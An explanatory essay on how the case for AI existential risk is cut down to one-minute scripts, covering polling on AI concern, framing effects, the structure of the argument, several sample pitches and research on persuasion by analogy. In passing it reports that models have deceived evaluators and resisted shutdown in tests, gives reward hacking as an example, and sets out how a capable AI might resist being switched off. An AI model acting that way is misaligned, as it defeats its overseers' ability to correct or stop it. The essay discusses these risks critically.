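# Explaining the Risks of AI in a Short Conversation

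## The message, the listeners and how persuasion is measured

Some people think advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous harm, and they want companies or governments to act on that. They often have a minute or two to explain why to somebody who has never studied the subject, perhaps on a doorstep, at a street stall, in a corridor outside a politician's office or at a family dinner. Many prepare a short script, an explanation that takes about a minute or less to say. Campaign groups, pollsters and academics have tried to find out which explanations change anybody's mind.

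The claim is that a handful of companies are building AI systems that may come to surpass people at most kinds of thinking, and that people may not be able to keep these systems under control because nobody fully understands how they work. Even their makers don't, which can sound odd because engineers usually know how their own machines work. But engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing it line by line. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score well on a vast number of examples. Nobody can yet reliably predict from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation.

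The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives a fuller version. In it, supporters of regulation point out that current models already pursue goals their operators did not set, and that in controlled tests they deceive evaluators and resist shutdown. These failures are manageable today, they argue, but would be intolerable in systems that run power grids or weapons, or that develop their own successors. Sceptics answer that AI is speeding up drug discovery and giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and that early rules would forfeit those gains and cede ground to China.

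### The terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. For example, a shop might tell its AI system to reduce complaints, and the system might hide the complaint form from customers. This case is fairly harmless because somebody will notice and fix it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, even after they notice the problem. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

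Advocates usually describe a misaligned system that slips out of control, after which humanity never recovers. Existential risk can also come from people misusing AI. A terrorist with a perfectly obedient system, for example, might design a catastrophic pandemic. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A listener who agrees that AI is dangerous may well have a different danger in mind from the speaker's.

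### Listeners who already have a view

Several kinds of people explain the risks of AI. Campaigners stand outside public buildings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes a photograph of a small group holding signs at New York's City Hall on 5 October, before a council hearing on AI safety. Canvassers knock on doors or stop passers-by. Researchers explain their own field to officials and reporters. Worried relatives have no training, but they can return to the subject later, and the listener already knows how far to trust them.

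Until about 2022, the conversation about AI risk was among philosophers, some computer scientists and the readers of a few internet forums. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. Since 2021, the polling organisation Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in mid-December 2022 to 52% by the summer of 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew reworded the question after the 2021 survey, but answers barely changed between 2021 and 2022, so the rewording can't explain the rise.

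The figure has since stayed nearly flat, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, contrary to accounts of a public steadily souring on AI.

Concern about AI jumped in early 2023 and then stayed at that level. Worry about extinction has risen more, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are worried rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

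The listener has usually heard of AI and used it, too. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, in which 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month. Most (57%) still expected AI to be good for medical research, so a speaker who treats all of AI as a menace contradicts something most listeners believe.

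*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from the end of September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

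Because a single poll can mislead, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five for the research site Our World in Data. All five used random samples and found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The margin depended on which answers people could choose. Pew allows a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good.

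These are American figures. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* places Americans near the pessimistic end of the countries it compares, so a script that suits Americans may meet much more optimistic listeners elsewhere.

### Worry without priority

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair if "a risk" means any chance at all, but the poll doesn't show that they think the disaster is probable. A person can reasonably feel somewhat concerned about a one-in-a-hundred chance of everybody dying.

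The number is much lower when a pollster asks about likelihood. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), from the political magazine The Argument, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

That second figure measures salience, which is how highly people rank an issue among the problems they care about. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. Subtracting them from the 27% who thought extinction likely leaves about 2% of voters who held the belief and ranked AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of the people who think extinction likely treat AI as a leading political issue, hardly more than the 6% among voters in general. Rounding makes the 7% uncertain, but the belief seems to have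 very little effect on people's priorities.

A voter can care about AI and still put rent and medical bills first, so "Don't care" is too harsh a headline. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change that. The poll didn't test either interpretation.

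However, Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research found AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. Both results can be right, because an issue can rank above abortion and still rank well below the cost of living. Polling on the November midterms fits that reading. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the top issues.

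### What the wording does

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects of it count for more in the listener's judgement. Pollsters can't avoid it, and support for a policy can vary with how a question frames it. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions.

The AI Policy Institute is an advocate. Its launch announcement, *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI*, described it as a body founded to advocate for oversight, with a core mission of demonstrating that the public has valid concerns and wants regulation. It now calls itself an independent research organisation, and its director separately runs a lobbying non-profit. The institute recruits poll respondents from opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Roser left such polls out of his comparison because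 they can go badly wrong. The institute does publish its full question wording, and it reports that YouGov got similar results when repeating some of the questions in 2023.

That published wording, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), shows that the two questions differed in the proposal as well as the format and the arguments, so the fall from 78% to 59% isn't purely a wording effect. The 78% comes from a choice between no regulation at all and mandatory guardrails that would stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The 59% comes from a support-or-oppose question about government testing for national security risks, which respondents answered just after reading critics' warning that it could slow American AI development.

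The same survey includes a cleaner comparison. The institute offered voters a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems, described in almost identical words, against two different alternatives. The ban was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when it was guardrails. An advocate of the ban could accurately quote the first figure, and an opponent the second.

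The institute's most quotable numbers deserve more suspicion. Eighty-four percent agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. The statement combined two claims and came with no counterargument, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out. The result is little evidence of how many Americans had already thought about loss of control.

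### Measuring a change of mind

Polls measure people's existing views, but judging a short script requires measuring what it changed. It might change any of four things. Belief is what the listener thinks is true or likely, such as that AI will cause extinction, which 27% expect. Concern is how much the matter troubles them, and 73% were concerned in Quinnipiac's poll. Policy support is what they want a government to do. In the same poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if development slowed as a result. Action is what they do, such as phoning a representative, giving money or changing a vote.

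Many people support AI safety standards without thinking extinction is likely. Even if everyone who thinks extinction is likely supports the standards, they make up less than a third of supporters, though this estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples. Most supporters evidently have some other reason. An advocate seeking policy support may therefore not need to convince people that extinction is likely, but one who wants them to call Congress has to make the issue a higher priority for them, and agreement alone won't do that.

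The simplest way to look for a change is a before-and-after study, in which people answer the same questions before and after hearing the message. Campaigners can do this in the street, but other things also shift answers between the two rounds. In a randomised experiment, the researcher decides by chance who hears the message and who joins a control group, which gets no message or an irrelevant one. Other influences on opinion should then affect both groups alike.

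In a hypothetical experiment, a campaigner recruits 2,000 strangers and tosses a coin to decide whether each hears a one-minute script about AI risk or one about recycling. Before and after the script, the campaigner asks everyone whether they worry about AI. That evening, a different person phones them with a survey on technology and doesn't mention the campaign.

| Share who say they worry about AI | Before | Straight after | That evening, to a stranger |
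|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the AI script | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| Heard about recycling | 40% | 45% | 45% |

The script's effect is 10 points, which is the 15-point rise in the top row minus the 5-point rise in the recycling group. The recycling group heard nothing about AI, and perhaps rose because the first question set them thinking. A before-and-after study would include only the top row, so its estimate of the script's effect would be 15 points.

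Even the 10-point gap may overstate the script's effect because of a demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. People who have just heard a campaigner explain why AI is frightening know which answer will please. The recycling group feels no such pressure on the AI question, so randomising doesn't remove the problem. By evening, with nobody to please, the gap is 5 points. Some of the drop could be due to forgetting rather than politeness, and to separate the two the researcher would need a stranger to ask the question within minutes of the script.

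Group size also matters, because chance alone can easily produce a gap of about 4 points with 1,000 people in each group and about 14 points with 100 in each. A 14-point gap would be enough to hide the whole effect.

The jump Pew found between 2022 and 2023 comes from a before-and-after comparison on a national scale. Within a few months, chatbots spread, newspapers ran many more stories about AI, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. We can't tell which of these caused the jump, because there is no group of Americans who weren't exposed to them to compare against.

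The results of street conversations also leave out people who walk away. Experiments partly avoid this problem, but often by paying people to read a text on a screen, and a paid reader will sit through a paragraph that a commuter wouldn't. Measuring what people do instead of what they say helps a little, but less if they are signing a petition in front of the person who wrote it.

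## How the case for AI risk is cut down to a minute

A speaker can say about 150 words in a minute. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) takes more than forty pages to set out the main argument for worrying about misaligned AI, so a one-minute script has to leave out almost all of it. Listeners can fill in some of the missing parts, but the conclusion doesn't follow if others are left out.

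### The full argument

The argument has four main steps:

1. Ability: AI systems will exceed human ability at the tasks that give people power, such as science, business and military planning.
2. Goals: the makers of these systems can't reliably set the goals they pursue.
3. Resistance: a capable system with other goals will resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.
4. Control: people may therefore lose control, perhaps permanently.

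The resistance step needs the most explaining. Suppose a company tells an AI system to win as many customers as it can. The system can't win customers after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, even if it has no fear of death or ill will toward the person at the switch. Money and computing power would also help it, just as they would if its goal were to prove theorems. Very different goals give a system reasons to seek the same few things, a pattern called instrumental convergence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives this as one of two main reasons to expect AI systems to go against human interests. The other is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want.

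All this assumes that the system has goals and acts on them. Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, makes that a separate premise because many people picture a future AI as a better chatbot or a talking encyclopedia. Linch expects AI systems that pursue goals mainly because there will be demand for them. A factory owner would like good advice on running the factory, but would pay more for a system that runs it.

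Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises. Two of them are that companies and governments will have strong incentives to build advanced AI systems, and that losing power to these systems would be a catastrophe. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and the conclusion needs all six. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

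Shortening the argument can make it look stronger than it is. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. With only two such steps, it would be 64%. A two-sentence script still depends on all six steps, but the listener may judge the conclusion as if it depended on only two. Splitting an argument into many steps can have the opposite effect, because people may add a little doubt at each step out of habit and end up with a tiny probability. Carlsmith wrote an appendix about such problems.

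The case for AI risk can be put honestly in two premises. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. But most of the paper covers four ways the argument could fail. The science might prove too hard, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. A campaigner who presents the two premises in a minute at someone's door has no time to cover these possibilities.

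### Claim, evidence and warrant

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin developed a way to check a short argument for gaps. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on his model, Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) describe it as a conversation with somebody who keeps asking questions. The speaker makes a claim, then offers evidence when asked what the claim is based on. The questioner then asks, "How do you get there?" The speaker answers with the warrant, the general rule that justifies moving from that kind of evidence to that kind of claim. A careful speaker also adds a qualifier, such as "probably", to show how strongly the evidence supports the claim.

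People often leave out the warrant, usually without harm. A woman might tell her father to get a hearing aid because he keeps turning up the television. The warrant, an example in the textbook *Elements of Argument*, is that a hearing aid helps most people hear better. He already believes that, so she doesn't need to say it.

In arguments about AI risk, the listener often can't readily supply the warrant, the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. "Chatbots lie, so we could lose control of AI" has evidence and a claim but no warrant, and a listener could fairly object that used-car salesmen also lie and haven't taken over the world.

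Even experts with hours to talk leave premises out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI. The models identified 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each, and marked every premise as stated or assumed. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated. Guests stated 91% of their factual premises and 95% of their forecasts, but only about two-thirds of their causal claims. In arguments about AI risk, the warrant (the premise that links the evidence to the conclusion) is often a causal claim, such as "a system with the wrong goal will resist being switched off".

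Causal claims also account for more than their share of disagreements. When the researchers paired optimists with pessimists on existential risk, causal claims made up about 29% of the premises but 40% of the underlying disagreements. Facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

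The 76% is an estimate because the language models had to infer the unspoken premises. Podcast guests also share a lot of background that a stranger at a bus stop lacks, so a script needs some facts. Still, cutting every causal link to make room for one more fact is probably a mistake.

### Four short scripts

*KISS AI Safety*, a 2026 post named after the engineers' motto "Keep It Simple, Stupid", gives a pitch in four sentences. Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* has a version in two steps. A computing student posted a longer pitch that begins with the mistakes AI already makes. *Simpler explanations of AGI risk*, written when GPT-4 was new, is a template with optional lines for different points in a conversation. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people.)

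In the table, "implied" means that a listener could work the step out from the rest of the script.

| Script | Ability | Goals | Resistance | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KISS AI Safety* | Implied | Implied | Left out | Stated |
| Center for AI Safety | Stated | Left out | Left out | Stated |
| Computing student's pitch | Implied | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| *Simpler explanations of AGI risk* | Stated | Stated | Implied | Stated |

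The four-sentence pitch goes roughly like this. Big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than people. Nobody understands how these machines work, and so far they lie, cheat and manipulate. If they carry on like that, we will lose control of our future or die.

The pitch doesn't explain how an AI that lies could lead to people losing control. People often catch liars, and an employer can sack one. The pitch needs a sentence explaining that a system able to out-plan us, with a goal it can't reach once it's off, could prevent us from switching it off. That sentence would express instrumental convergence in plain words. *KISS AI Safety* rightly lists "instrumental convergence" among the terms to avoid in public, but the pitch leaves out the idea as well as the term.

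The author also argues that climate change is harder to explain, and challenges readers to describe the greenhouse effect in four sentences. One reader did, explaining that carbon dioxide lets visible light through but blocks infrared. The Sun's energy arrives mostly as visible light and leaves mostly as infrared, so some of it stays. The Earth then warms until it gives off enough extra heat to make up for the blockage, much as water rises in a half-blocked sink. A listener could follow this explanation from cause to effect, which isn't possible with the AI pitch.

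The pitch is also far too certain. It includes an "if", but the only outcomes it describes after that are a disaster and a worse one. Carlsmith thinks the danger is serious, yet his later estimate of the risk was still only "more than 10%". The author reports that the pitch works, even on people with no technical background, but the evidence is the author's own conversations.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, makes the case more carefully in two steps: many experts believe we will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and there is a good chance that we won't be able to control them. "A good chance" qualifies the control step, and "many experts believe" is evidence of a kind for the ability step. The control step rests only on the assumption that nobody can control something smarter than themselves, though people often do. A company's board can dismiss engineers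 much cleverer than its members, and a patient can refuse a brilliant surgeon. This works partly because the engineers and the surgeon want roughly what their employers and patients want, and partly because they accept being overruled. The script omits the goals and resistance steps, which would address whether the same is true of AIs.

The Center offers the two steps as a core idea that a speaker can expand, and in the same guide it tells people to give "context, not scripts". The two steps work as an opening line, but if the conversation ends there, the listener hasn't heard a reason to believe them.

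The computing student's pitch has the best warrants of the four. It begins with reward hacking, in which an AI system that earns points for doing a task finds a way to get the points without doing what people wanted. The student's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that was set to avoid bumping into walls and learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on its back. The pitch then moves to a much more capable system whose goal is to make paperclips. This system would understand that people don't want it to turn their electronics into paperclips, but would pursue the goal anyway. It might also see that people would try to stop it, and get rid of them first.

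A commenter who had read argumentation theory praised the argument's order, from evidence to warrant to claim, and particularly liked the distinction between what an AI understands you to want and what it pursues. That distinction answers the common objection that a truly intelligent machine would know what we meant.

The student's pitch makes one mistake, which is to say that the AI does what people "programmed it with". Engineers train modern systems, so nobody programs their goals in that sense. The student's wording makes the problem sound like a coding error that a more careful programmer would avoid. Linch more accurately says that we can only grow and shape these systems.

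The pitch also assumes the ability step, since it describes what an incredibly smart AI would do without giving a reason to expect one. A listener who thinks such systems are a century away could agree with all of it and not worry. The student couldn't recall ever failing to convince anybody this way, but counted one classmate's "hmm" as reluctant agreement.

In the conversation template, the speaker first asks why something smarter than us wouldn't become our overlord, then compares our prospects with those of species we have accidentally wiped out. The author suggests that this is enough for some listeners. For others, the speaker adds that these systems won't be tools but something more like a new species with its own goals, that they will outsmart us, that nobody knows how to make them nice, and that people need to work this out quickly. The only evidence given is for the claim that they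 will outsmart us, and it is now badly dated. GPT-4 passing exams was news in 2023, but by February 2026 Linch could describe AI as level, or nearly level, with skilled professionals at coding and competition mathematics.

The template's weakest line is that there's "no good reason" to think the AI will be nice. That isn't a reason to expect harm, since we also have no particular reason to think a stranger on a train is nice. The template needs a positive reason for conflict, and Cappelen and colleagues have several, each of which would fit in a sentence. AI systems run on energy and computer chips, which people also want. People intend to stay in charge of these systems, which gives a system with other goals a motive to resist. Companies will also build AI workers to help them beat their rivals, so the systems will take sides between people from the start.

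*Simpler explanations of AGI risk* offers the template "with low certainty" and says it has worked only with the right emotional tone.

### When the script proves too much

Another short version, a two-paragraph argument posted online, went wrong by claiming more than it needed. It said that an AI better than people at achieving arbitrary goals in the real world would be very scary, because whatever it tried to do would happen. A sceptical reader asked what would happen if the AI tried to travel faster than light, prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or destroy the sun within a second. The AI would obviously fail, so the reader wanted to know which goals a realistic AI, built fairly soon, could achieve. The reader saw no existential risk if those goals stopped short of wiping out humanity.

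The objection is right about the wording. Being better than people at something doesn't mean succeeding at it. The best high jumper in the world can't jump over a house. "Arbitrary goals" also lets a sceptical listener pick a silly example.

A script can meet the objection by naming the abilities that matter. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. People keep control of the world by being good at these things, so a system that was better at all of them wouldn't need to break any laws of physics to take control. The sceptic could still reasonably ask whether these abilities would be enough to overcome billions of people who noticed what was happening. A minute isn't long enough to settle that, but the argument would then be about practical abilities rather than physical limits.

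The same reader complained that the argument relied on genies granting wishes too literally, since genies don't exist. A script can leave them out without losing anything, because the example of a robot vacuum illustrates the same point about goals with a real machine.

### The search for a single line

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety ran a competition, with $20,000 in prizes, for arguments as short as one line, with one-liners limited to 25 words. The organisers wanted material for policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. The center's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* reports that the competition received over 800 entries, and that 29 volunteers and the center's staff picked out roughly the best tenth. The center didn't rank these because it lacked the data, and it suggested that anyone planning to use them on the public contact it first.

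One critic objected that the contest paid for arguments that were convincing rather than true, and only for arguments on one side. The rules banned misleading entries, and the staff checked facts. But fact-checking doesn't catch an argument that leaves out the reasoning linking its evidence to its conclusion, and most one-liners have no room for that reasoning. The entries in *$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition* include a warning that Siri will one day design bioweapons and a paraphrase of Eminem about getting only one shot.

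Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, showed that the case can be cut down to a minute when he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. His line is almost entirely a warrant. It explains how a system could kill people without malice, but leaves the speaker to supply the evidence that such a system might exist.

### What plain words cost

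In its guide, the Center for AI Safety recommends saying "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment". The Center's shorter guide, *How to Talk About AI Safety*, gives similar advice, but it introduces "artificial super-intelligence" in its second sentence and uses "existential threat" at the end. Plain words save time and spare listeners from having to admit they don't know what "alignment" means, but they also change the claim slightly, which sometimes matters.

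"Human extinction" is narrower than "existential risk". Cappelen and colleagues separate extinction from a drastic fall in population, from a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, and from AI systems holding political control. A listener who can't see how a computer would kill everyone may dismiss "extinction" but find it believable that people could lose their say over the future. "Worst-case outcomes" is too broad, because a listener might take it to mean losing their job. "Losing control for good" is about as short and is closer to the conclusion of most of these scripts.

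"Keeping AIs under human control" also differs from alignment, because control is about whether people can stop a system and alignment is about what the system pursues. A system with terrible goals is harmless if somebody can reliably switch it off, and one that nobody can switch off might be fine if its goals are good. A listener who hears only about control may conclude that the world just needs a better off switch, so the speaker has to mention goals too.

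The phrase "smarter than us" causes trouble too. It invites a debate about what "smarter" means, which *Simpler explanations of AGI risk* warns speakers to avoid. It may also claim more than the argument needs. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities, running much of the economy and many weapons, could be dangerous without any of them being a genius. Linch writes of systems better than humans at "almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks", which is accurate but awkward to say aloud. "Better than people at science, business and war" is easier to say and nearly as precise.

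Words like "might" and "probably" are tempting to cut because they sound weak, but without them a listener hears a guess about the future in the same tone as a fact about the present. According to a comment under *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, Linch deliberately removed many signs of uncertainty to make the piece more pleasant to read. Such cuts may well have that effect, but they aren't always needed to save time, since "could" takes no longer to say than "will".

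### A script in 118 words, then in 40

The script below uses the student's vacuum cleaner example and is meant to include a warrant wherever a listener is likely to need one. It takes about 50 seconds to say.

| Sentence | Job |
|---|---|
| A few companies are trying to build AI that beats people at the work that gives us power, such as science, business and war. | Introduces the ability step and names the abilities |
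| They might succeed, because AI now does jobs it couldn't do last year. | Evidence for the ability step |
| Engineers can't simply type in its goals, so they reward it for good results. | Warrant: why a vacuum cleaner tells us anything about other AI |
| One robot vacuum got points for avoiding bumps, and learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors behind. | Evidence for the goals step |
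| So a very capable AI could end up pursuing something we never intended. | Claim of the goals step |
| Whatever its goal, it couldn't reach it if we switched it off, so it would have a reason to stop us. | Warrant: the resistance step |
| And if it's better than us at planning, we could lose control for good. | Conclusion, with "could" as the qualifier |

The script is still weakest just before the end, where it moves from an AI having a reason to stop people to an AI being able to stop them. Its only support for that step is the phrase "better than us at planning." Somebody who shares LeCun's optimism would reply that engineers will meet the problem in weaker systems first and fix it there. This is a serious objection, and the script contains no answer to it.

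Cut to 40 words, it becomes:

> Companies are building AI that could beat people at almost everything. Nobody can reliably set its goals. If it gets the wrong ones, it will have a reason to stop us switching it off, and it may be able to.

The one-minute version keeps all four steps, but it reduces the control step to "it may be able to" and omits that the loss could be permanent. It also drops both pieces of evidence and the explanation of training, without which "nobody can reliably set its goals" is a bare assertion. The listener learns that the AI would have a reason to resist but not what the reason is. "Almost everything" replaces science, business and war, so a listener can again raise the speed-of-light objection.

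The speaker can add back most of what was cut if the listener asks questions. The sentence about reaching its goal answers "Why would it want to stop us?", and the vacuum cleaner example answers "Why can't they set its goals?" The speaker could instead keep the vacuum cleaner in the short version, since it is probably the part people would remember. But it takes up 19 of the 40 words, which leaves 21 to connect a vacuum cleaner driving backwards to humanity losing control of its future.

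## How an analogy changes what a listener thinks

A speaker with 40 words has little room to explain why one thing leads to another. An analogy applies conclusions from a familiar case (the source) to an unfamiliar one (the target), so it can save words if the listener already understands the source. Someone who knows how a panicking crowd can crush people at a theatre door may need only one more sentence to understand how a rumour can ruin a bank.

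Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how people understand analogies, but they have less evidence that analogies persuade people. Most of that evidence comes from experiments on metaphors, which can be as short as one word and don't explain the comparison.

### A crowd and a bank

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) proposes that people understand an analogy by matching relations, meaning how the parts of each case affect one another, even if the parts themselves don't look alike. *Analogical Learning and Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2013) likewise defines an analogy by the pattern of relations that two cases share, even if their objects differ.

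Suppose a speaker says, "A bank run is like a crowd rushing for the exit." The listener first has to recall the source of the analogy, which is how crowds behave. Everyone can leave a theatre safely if everyone walks. But anyone who expects others to run has a reason to run too, and the running causes the crush.

Next, the listener aligns the two cases:

| Theatre | Bank |
|---|---|
| The door lets out a few people at a time | The bank keeps only part of its savers' money as cash |
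| Anyone who expects a rush has a reason to rush | Anyone who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw |
| The rush causes the crush | The withdrawals cause the bank to fail |

The rows matter more as a chain of causes than individually. In Gentner's theory, people prefer to match whole systems of connected relations over isolated similarities, such as banks and theatres both having doors.

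In the third step, the listener carries over an inference. The listener knows that a false shout of "Fire!" can kill people in a building that isn't burning. The speaker never mentioned rumours, but the listener can now work out that a false rumour could ruin a healthy bank. *Analogy*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls these additions "candidate inferences". They are only candidates because the target, here the bank, might not work the same way.

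The last step is to check each inference. The one about rumours is right, because even a sound bank has lent out most of its savers' money and can't get it back in an afternoon. Another inference is that the last savers in the queue will lose everything, like the last people out of a burning theatre. That is often wrong, because many governments guarantee deposits up to a limit. The guarantee is a disanalogy, a difference between source and target that makes the inference fail.

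Aligning two cases also makes some differences between them easier to spot. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, differences between things that play the same role in both cases tend to "pop out" of the comparison. Once listeners have matched the savers to the audience, they can easily see that a government can give savers their money back but can't revive somebody who died in the crush. A speaker who offers an analogy therefore also shows a sceptic where to look for objections.

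### Where listeners go wrong

People who have to find their own comparison often choose one that looks similar but works differently. Someone hearing about a bank run, for example, might think of a robbery, because both involve a bank losing a lot of money. But a bank run can happen without any wrongdoing, and more guards wouldn't stop it. Experiments in the 1980s found that people often failed to think of a useful earlier case even when it was still in their memory, and that they tended to think of cases with superficial similarities. Later researchers disputed parts of this.

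A speaker who supplies the source avoids that problem, but the listener may still match the wrong features. For example, banking by phone lets all of a bank's customers try to withdraw their money at once, but somebody who pictures a bank run as a crowd outside the building could conclude that phone banking would prevent one.

An analogy doesn't help a listener who is unfamiliar with its source, the thing the new subject is compared to. *Mental Models of Electricity* argues that analogies select certain aspects of existing knowledge, so the listener must have some knowledge to select from. Comparing an atom to the solar system explains little to somebody who doesn't know why planets stay in orbit. A listener who misunderstands the source will probably carry the mistake over to the new subject.

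Some listeners don't check which inferences from an analogy are sound. The theatre comparison makes sense as a whole, so they can easily accept everything that seems to follow from it, including that the last savers lose everything. In a minute-long conversation they have little time to sort the good inferences from the bad ones, and a speaker who wants them to agree has little reason to help.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

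The best-known experiments on metaphor and opinion concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. A later verb in each version also matched its metaphor, but the crime figures were identical. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

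Among students who read a text describing crime as a beast, 74% suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read one describing it as a virus. The rest mostly suggested reforms, such as better schools or less poverty. That 18-point gap is big for a change of a few words. Asked which part of the text had influenced them most, most students underlined the statistics, and only 3% chose the metaphor.

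The researchers then looked for the cause of the gap. In a second experiment, the passages differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was still 17 points. In a third, people wrote a synonym for one of the two words and then read about Addison with no metaphor. The groups barely differed, at 64% and 65%. Evidently readers have to apply the idea to crime, not just think about beasts. Structure-mapping would predict this, since people can't align a source with a target they haven't connected it to.

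The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. When it opened the paragraph, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to look into policing or punishment. When it came in the last sentence, 31% of the beast group and 36% of the virus group did, a difference that could easily be chance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that an early metaphor affects how people interpret everything after it. If so, a speaker should begin with the analogy.

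### The dispute over replication

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original experiments had no version that described crime without a metaphor, so it is hard to tell whether calling crime a beast made people tougher on it, calling it a virus made them softer, or both. They added a version that called crime a "problem". They also wrote texts without phrases that might have reinforced either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened".

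Four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, found no effect of the metaphor used to describe crime. The first three had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026. In the two experiments that asked for opinions beforehand, people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. That shift is uncertain because the question before the reading was about the country's ten largest cities, while the one afterwards was about the city in the text.

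The original researchers replied in Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They blamed the fact that both teams had counted one of the five policy options, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, as enforcement. In 2011 people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but a new group in 2014 rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one of their own. In both, people who had read about a beast were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement.

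Reclassifying an answer after seeing a disappointing result is suspicious, even with new ratings to justify it. Under the old classification, the combined data from these two experiments showed the opposite of the predicted effect, with the virus group giving tougher answers than the beast group. A further experiment is more convincing. It asked 521 people to choose between just two policies, street patrols and education. In the beast group, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% in the virus group, a difference that is only narrowly statistically significant.

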